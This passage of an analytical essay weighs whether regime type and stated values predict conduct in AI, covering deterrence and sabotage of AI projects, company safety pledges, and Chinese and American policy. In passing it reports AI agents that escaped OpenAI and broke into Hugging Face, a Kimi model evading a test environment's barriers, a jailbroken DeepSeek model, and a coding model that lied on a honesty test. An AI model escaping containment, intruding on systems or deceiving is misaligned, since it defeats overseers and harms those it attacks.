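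AI may make regime type matter more for nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the rebel leader study, argues that autocrats distrust their soldiers and might automate nuclear launches to prevent disobedience. But he also expects states to take such risks when they doubt that their weapons could survive an attack. Russia and North Korea fit both explanations, so they cannot show which is right. China is more useful because Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain by an autocrat's distrust of soldiers. But this is only a promise, and outsiders cannot check whether China keeps it because its conduct is secret.

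### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system, and might dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states would therefore want to stop the project, and each government would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance.

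The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies watch the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the training of the model, so that it turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces bomb the data centers or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centers or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

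Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. To keep it stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centers far from cities, accept inspections and avoid hardening their projects against attack. They also want to keep advanced chips away from "rogue actors" and in the hands of "more responsible states". Waltz thought almost any ruler with nuclear weapons would learn caution, so he had no need to sort states this way. Their proposal does sort them, which brings back the judgments of character that Waltz's theory was meant to avoid.

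Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not be enough to deter a government from pursuing an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A government whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would lose by stopping the project itself, so it might as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, deters because it leaves the attacker far worse off than if it had done nothing.

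Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help without stopping every project. A government that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable defense of a more modest proposal, in which MAIM slows a race. That is much less than mutual assured destruction was supposed to achieve.

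Sabotage also requires knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that the proposal also assumes a stage of progress at which outsiders can both see the danger and still prevent it. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier limits.

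Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that MAIM is preemption and does not depend on retaliation or on identifying the saboteur. That answers critics who say it lacks the conditions for nuclear deterrence, but it also means that the peaceful record of nuclear deterrence offers MAIM little support. The American debate in 1963 and 1964 over bombing China's nuclear sites is a closer precedent. Even a successful raid on Baotou would have missed the plant that was making the bomb's uranium. Data centers are easier to see than enrichment plants were, but it is no easier to tell what their computers are doing.

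Fearon's argument is a more basic challenge, because it removes much of the motive for sabotage. A state that could still destroy its rival's cities would have less reason to panic about the rival's AI. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Loss of control would remain a reason to intervene even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

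Other researchers draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. The disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the analogy. Cold War strategists thought exposed cities and protected missiles were stabilizing. A data center resembles a city because its owner's economy depends on it, and it resembles a missile force because it may produce military power. The nuclear record can't settle which comparison should determine how well to protect it.

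### What the analogy leads people to recommend

Goldstein and Salib conclude that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if deterrence holds, and that everyone will be in danger, whoever wins, if AI breaks it. They expect the winner to do better in proxy wars, where neither side would risk its own cities. That fits the evidence that nuclear rivals are more likely to engage in indirect conflict, and AI could make such conflict more common.

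In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. Nuclear history lends some support to both. American generals urged preventive war while the Soviet arsenal was still small and growing, and the false alarm at Moorestown came from a radar that the United States had hurriedly turned toward Cuba. Kreps's solution also requires a clear end to the uncertainty. China's 1964 test showed the world that it had the bomb, but no comparable explosion will show that AGI has arrived.

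Ferguson compares the present to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China will act before the American lead in AI grows, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and so gaining control over the island's chip factories. He proposes that the two countries agree on arms control and stop other states from getting models as strong as Mythos.

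Ferguson bases this forecast partly on the "paranoid psychology of any Marxist-Leninist leader" and partly on a rational fear of an American cyberattack. China's nuclear record gives little support to forecasts from communist psychology alone, and a government of any kind could share the fear. The comparison with the 1940s also overlooks that China now has about 600 nuclear warheads, while the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly. If Fearon is right that AI won't neutralize China's warheads, China has much less reason to gamble on striking first.

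### What carries over

| Lesson or condition from the nuclear record | Does it carry over to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear retaliation deters invasion | Yes | AI is unlikely to find and destroy every weapon |
| Good intentions do not prevent accidents | Yes | Complex systems can fail under any government or company |
| Technology leaks to other actors | Yes, more strongly | A thief can copy a model without taking it away |
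| Regime type helps predict how a government treats its own people | Yes, more strongly | AI is itself a tool for watching and policing them |
| Victims can identify and punish attackers | In part | Bombing is obvious, but cyberattacks and sabotage can stay hidden |
| Few actors hold the technology | In part | Training the best models is expensive, but copying them is cheap |
| Holders fear destroying themselves | In part | Losing control could harm the holder, but the risk is uncertain and stopping alone does not remove it |
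| The technology spreads slowly | No | Competitors can catch up within months |
| Possession is clearly different from use | No | The same model does civilian and military work |
| Years without an attack are evidence of restraint | No | Every holder uses AI constantly |

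## Do AI companies do what they say they value?

Several leading AI companies exist because their founders distrusted whoever was ahead at the time. The companies have also published many promises about how they will behave, some of which outsiders can check. Their conduct is therefore a fairly direct test of whether stated values predict behavior.

### Companies founded on distrust

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certain to develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. That December they and several others announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity without having to earn a return for investors.

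The founders soon distrusted each other as well. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. But they thought the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him become a dictator too. Musk left the board in 2018, and the next year OpenAI created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with other former employees. He has since said the split was partly about whether a company's leaders are sincere. Musk started xAI in 2023, after accusing OpenAI of abandoning its purpose.

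In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic was meant to lower the risk from the whole industry. His idea, which he calls a "Race to the Top", was that if a careful company succeeded, recruits and customers would favor it and its competitors would copy its methods. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023, which is some evidence for this idea. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the field.

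By then, people who distrusted one laboratory had founded three more. Some of them may have judged their rivals correctly, but each responded by building another competitor, which made it harder for any one company to slow down. Future founders can also cite distrust of existing companies as a reason to start their own.

### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect the weights of unreleased models and report what their models could and could not do, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

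Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found enough evidence that the company had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the rest.

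The 16 companies scored about 52% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. Companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret, and they had not promised to publish the details. Weight security had three indicators per company, and the companies earned 8 of the 48 possible points, or 17%. If the 11 companies with zeros had secretly met all three requirements, the true average would have been about 85% (41 out of 48). Some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to protect. The 17% average is therefore weak evidence that the companies broke their promise, though it is good evidence that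 outsiders could not verify whether they kept it.

Wang and colleagues scored companies generously in other ways. They gave full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images to companies that make neither. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. These results fit the view that companies mainly keep the promises that suit their business. However, the study cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because it does not measure what the companies would have done without them.

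### Grades from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but more recent conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each company's overall grade is an average of its six area grades.

| Company | Home | Index grade | White House indicators met |
|---|---|---|---|
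| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | 80% |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | C (2.01) | 77% (all of Google) |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | 67% |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | Did not sign |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | Did not sign |
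| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | Did not sign |

The company with the most prominent safety mission ranked first, which is some evidence that stated values help predict a company's behavior. But xAI received an F, even though its founder had warned about AI for years and had helped start OpenAI out of fear of Google. The three failing companies come from the United States, China and France, so a company's home country did not determine its grade either.

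The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This partly undermines its own grades, because the reviewers also relied mostly on what companies publish and had to assume that official reports were true.

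The institute also campaigns on AI. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. One indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement. That is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so it would count for only a sixtieth of the overall grade if reviewers had weighted everything equally. The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them are prominent critics who worry about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add the safeguards they need. The low grades therefore partly reflect the reviewers' standards, but the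 companies' own documents show that they weakened their promises.

### Who decides whether a rule applies?

Some companies have kept a written safety rule but decided that it did not cover the model they wanted to release. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has collected.

The plainest mismatch between an AI company's words and its actions involves xAI. In August 2025, it published a policy that barred it from releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to coding models.

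Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update made a model much more capable. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the old evaluations covered the new version, then said it had done more. OpenAI released a coding model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, and argued that its policy was ambiguous about whether extra safeguards against misaligned behavior were necessary. Google and OpenAI have better excuses than xAI does. But in all three cases the company that wanted to release the model also interpreted the rule, and no outside body could overrule it before the release.

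### What makes a promise worth believing?

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between governments, which also have reasons to lie about their intentions. A costly signal is an action that would hurt an insincere actor too much to be worth taking. In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government sinks costs when it gives up resources immediately, whatever happens afterward, for example by building a base to defend an ally. A government ties its hands when it will suffer only if it later breaks its word, for example because voters would punish a leader for breaking a public promise.

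Suppose a company does not care about safety but would gain $1 billion if people thought it did. It would spend $100 million on a safety laboratory for that reputation, so the laboratory alone would not prove that the company was sincere. Spending $2 billion would be better evidence, because only a company that also valued safety for its own sake would think it worthwhile. When a company ties its hands with a promise, it weighs the costs and gains later, when it is tempted to break the promise. If breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost trust, the company would break it to gain $5 billion but not to gain $200 million.

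In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use these ideas to ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Their reasoning also applies to companies. A company that only says it values safety has given up nothing and risked almost nothing. A precise promise constrains the company a little, because other people can see if it breaks the promise. The xAI limit did this, since anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%, but the embarrassment did not stop the release. Better evidence comes from cases in which keeping a promise began to hurt the company.

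### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more specific than other companies' promises. It listed dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

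In the policy's first two years, Anthropic loosened some parts and added new requirements. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. In May 2025, the month it first put its stronger safeguards into effect, it decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and the lapses it admitted were small.

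The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations:

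- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and it cannot yet make a strong case that its model is safe.
- It has strong evidence that every serious competitor can make such a case, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs.

Neither condition covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in which a promise to pause would cost the most.

Anthropic (2026) defends the change in an accompanying post, arguing that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also says that it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that it doubted any company could meet the highest security standards alone. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives another reason in a passage quoted by Gallagher. He says the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure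 to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think Anthropic gave in to it.

These are serious arguments, and a pause by one company might do little good. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like this one when they became inconvenient, because investors would not pay for expensive training runs and then accept a long delay. Their argument was based on the companies' circumstances and did not question anyone's sincerity, and events have so far supported it. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

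The promise did not bind Anthropic strongly enough to last. The company changed it before keeping it required a sacrifice, since by its own account the race it feared had not yet arrived. Anthropic lost some trust by dropping the promise. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the institute still ranked Anthropic first. The company also sold shares to the public nine months later.

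Anthropic replaced the firm commitment with nonbinding public goals, and it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. This is real safety work, but it is weaker evidence of how the company behaves under pressure, because Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach and judges its own success.

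### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published its best-known AI promise, a set of principles that listed things it would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violate international norms.

At first, the pledge seems to have led Google to give up possible business. That October, it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may have given up less than it appeared to.

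In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that there was now a global competition over AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. Google justified dropping one stated value by appealing to another, which depends on the expectation that democracies will handle AI well.

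The change did Google little known harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers mention dissent among DeepMind's employees over military contracts, but Google remained one of the leading developers. Later that year the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, which Patell and Guest cite as evidence of the government's interest in military AI. OpenAI and Meta had also retreated from earlier bans on military work, so Google's change fits an industry-wide pattern better than a shift in values specific to Google.

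### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was more eager to work with the armed forces than its reputation might suggest. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Pentagon the Department of War.) But Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

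In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful purposes". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell set a deadline of Friday, February 27, and threatened to end the partnership and declare the company a supply-chain risk, according to Common Dreams. He also said that the military had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, as DW reported, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. In Parnell's account, the dispute was about whether a company could tell the armed forces how to use what they had bought. The day before the deadline, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026).

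Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon carried out its threat to designate the company a supply chain risk, which lets it exclude Claude from its supply chain. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting, finding "ample support" for the decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

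Anthropic has not published how much the dispute has cost it. It could afford to lose the contract, since $200 million is about 1% of the $20 billion in yearly revenue that it was reportedly approaching that spring. The designation was a larger and less predictable risk because it could also deter the Pentagon's many contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The company knew about both threats when it refused, so its refusal is the best evidence that any of these companies would give up revenue to keep a stated value.

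The refusal had benefits too. Anthropic's own employees praised it, as did critics of the administration. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice the company is known for. So an insincere company might also have refused, if it expected to gain more from its reputation than it would lose by refusing the Pentagon. That seems less likely here, because nobody could have known in February how far the government would go.

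Anthropic's limits were also narrow. The surveillance limit protects Americans but does little for the foreigners Tomás B. asked about on LessWrong. The weapons limit allows the military to use Claude in choosing targets as long as a person makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate the company's limits. A company can therefore keep its commitments and still contribute to serious harm if they rule out very little.

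### Will today's choices predict tomorrow's?

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a financial filing on November 10 that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected of future models. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. This went further than Anthropic's own rules required, because its rewritten policy doesn't require a pause at this threshold.

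Anthropic cannot get back the weeks it lost to its training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The company is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

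But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If they were rewarding the delay, though, an insincere company might have delayed the release for the money. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The shorter voluntary wait is consistent with both its argument that it can't slow down alone and ordinary self-interest.

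Even a sincere sacrifice might be weak evidence of what a company would do with much more powerful AI. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that restrains an actor today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer or stronger, so an insincere actor could behave well for years while it waits for that point. Anthropic gave up a contract worth at most $200 million in 2026. If it someday had a model that could earn trillions of dollars or overpower its rivals, the temptation would be thousands of times larger, and no company has yet faced anything like it.

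They also describe a type shift problem, in which the actor itself changes. New people may take over, or the same people may come to want different things, perhaps because of the power they now have. Hassabis reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. In 2025 he co-wrote the post explaining why Google had dropped its pledge. He may have been sincere both times, but someone who had judged his values correctly in 2014 would still have made the wrong forecast.

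## Do China and the United States handle AI as their political systems would suggest?

The political systems of China and the United States have been a fairly good guide to how their AI companies behave, but a worse guide to how their governments do. One would expect Chinese developers to test and disclose less than American ones, because no opposition party or free press can embarrass them, and this has mostly been the case. But Chinese regulators were planning for AI that escapes human control while President Trump was publicly rejecting new safety rules. Judging by political system, one might have expected the American government to regulate a technology that its own makers call dangerous, and the Chinese government to care mainly about staying in power.

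### Two figures about Chinese laboratories

Anthropic's *2028* paper takes a low view of Chinese safety practice. As evidence, it reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks.

The second figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI sent overtly malicious requests to DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

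The count of 3 in 13 is based on what laboratories published, so a laboratory that kept its test results private looks the same as one that ran no tests. The White House scores on weight security have the same weakness. Anthropic also gives no matching count for American companies.

CAISI's result is more informative because the agency applied the same test to both countries' models. However, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This mandate gives CAISI a reason to publicize the faults of Chinese models, but the gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's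 Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN requests far more often than leading American models did.

Still, CAISI tested one DeepSeek model against one well-known technique, which American companies had probably worked to block. A model that refuses more also isn't always more useful for safety. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Hugging Face said it analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

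That accident involved an American developer, but the following month a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the barriers of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. Neither country's developers can reliably keep their models inside a test environment.

### What Moonshot gave up

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

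Removing the data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals fairly easily, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it. This mattered for K3.1 Pro because Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

Moonshot made a small sacrifice. It gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the score would otherwise have gained from one model to the next, or about a sixth. It still released a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor, in a form that it could never recall. A company that cared only about its reputation might have accepted a loss of that size, particularly if it had foreign customers to reassure.

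Even so, the release weakens the case for blaming the CCP for Chinese carelessness, because the party governed Moonshot both in April, when the assessors criticized K2.5, and in October. Something else must have changed, perhaps pressure from customers or regulators, or the company's own view of the danger. But the two findings concern different risks, so K3.1 Pro may still answer questions about biological weapons that American models would refuse.

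### Being behind

Chinese laboratories also have less money and fewer chips than the leading American ones, and are trying to catch up. Comparing them with Western companies that are also behind is one way to separate the effects of these conditions from those of the regime. The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek failed, and so did two Western companies, xAI and Mistral.

| Group | Companies | Average grade points |
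|---|---|---|
| Western leaders | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.32 |
| Other Western companies | Meta, xAI, Mistral | 0.77 |
| Chinese companies | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.74 |

The six Western companies average 1.54, about twice the Chinese figure. Without the three leaders, the difference almost disappears. Mistral, a trailing laboratory in a democracy, has the lowest grade of the nine companies.

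This suggests a company's position in the race explains more of its grade than its country does. But the sample is only nine companies, and money could pay for both a lead and a large safety team. Above all, no Chinese company has led the field, so nobody knows whether one that did would become as careful as the American leaders or stay as it is.

A shortage of chips is a less convincing explanation. Publishing test results takes hardly any computing power, and xAI failed the index despite having some of the largest data centers in the world. Still, the shortage is severe and may make Chinese companies reluctant to use their chips for safety tests. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at top Chinese laboratories call the shortage a main constraint on their models.

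Commercial strategy probably matters too. A company that is behind can win users by giving its model away, as Mistral and several Chinese laboratories have done, but it then loses control over the safeguards. CAISI's test and the index both penalize that choice, regardless of the company's country.

A country's political system could still strongly affect who gets to use a model. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the CCP would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. A Chinese company could not easily have refused. Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, and the American government punished it, but the company is still in business and contesting the punishment in court.

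### What China requires

At the national level, China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The same rules require the chatbot's output to uphold "core socialist values". Someone who knew only that China was a one-party state could have predicted that its strictest rules would be about what a chatbot may say.

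The forecaster would have been less likely to predict that Chinese authorities would go on to address the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024, China's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework that included a scenario in which AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, AsiaOne reports. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

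These frameworks are non-binding guidance. The regulator and other agencies went further in May 2026, when they issued rules for AI agents. Under those rules, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final decision. But the rules set no minimum level of performance for developers to meet in making these improvements. China's standards also allow companies to commission outside safety assessments but don't require them.

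On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These are still plans, and the value of the standards will depend on whether anyone enforces them against a company that China wants to succeed.

### An essay in the party's journal

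Two essays show how unsettled official thinking in China is. On September 13, 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that his first concern was threats to social stability, such as faked videos and foreign influence operations, and his second was cyberthreats. He did not mention human extinction. That week China also dismissed American warnings about extinction as fearmongering.

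On November 16, *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, published a very different essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It said frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an AI rapidly improving itself in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

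The essay undermines the common belief that Chinese officials don't take these dangers seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are openly working toward the self-improving AI that the essay warns about. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

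### Washington retreats and the states legislate

Under President Biden, the United States led several international efforts on AI safety. His administration introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries, including China, supported. Much of this faded under Trump, according to Kraus. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, and that summer the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

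By September 2026, after months of incidents involving escaped agents, Trump had not changed his mind. He said winning the competition with China would help deal with AI's risks, and he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he said the only "guardrail" AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). This is an odd argument from the leader of a democracy, because the case for democratic control of AI depends on courts, legislatures and voters being able to restrain a president who lacks those qualities.

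Several American states have passed their own AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three most important.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
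| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

These laws rely mainly on disclosure, which suits a country with journalists and courts, where someone is likely to notice if a company ignores the framework it published. But the fines are small. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's revenue. For Anthropic, whose revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in the spring of 2026, the maximum would be about 0.005%.

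The state laws may not last either. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that gave federal regulators 60 days to write a legal definition of "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to bring the states' rules under federal control. The same day, the White House announced a voluntary safety commitment by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The American record on such commitments gives little reason to expect this one could replace a law.

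Trump's views do not explain the whole retreat, because other democracies have made similar moves. France proposed in 2022 that the European Union's AI law should cover general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. France had remained a democracy, but it now had an AI company to protect, Mistral, which was founded between the two dates. A co-founder, the former French minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of the rules "could kill Mistral". Kraus also names competition with China and industry lobbying as causes of the wider shift.

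### What did Trump and Xi agree?

The two leaders met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

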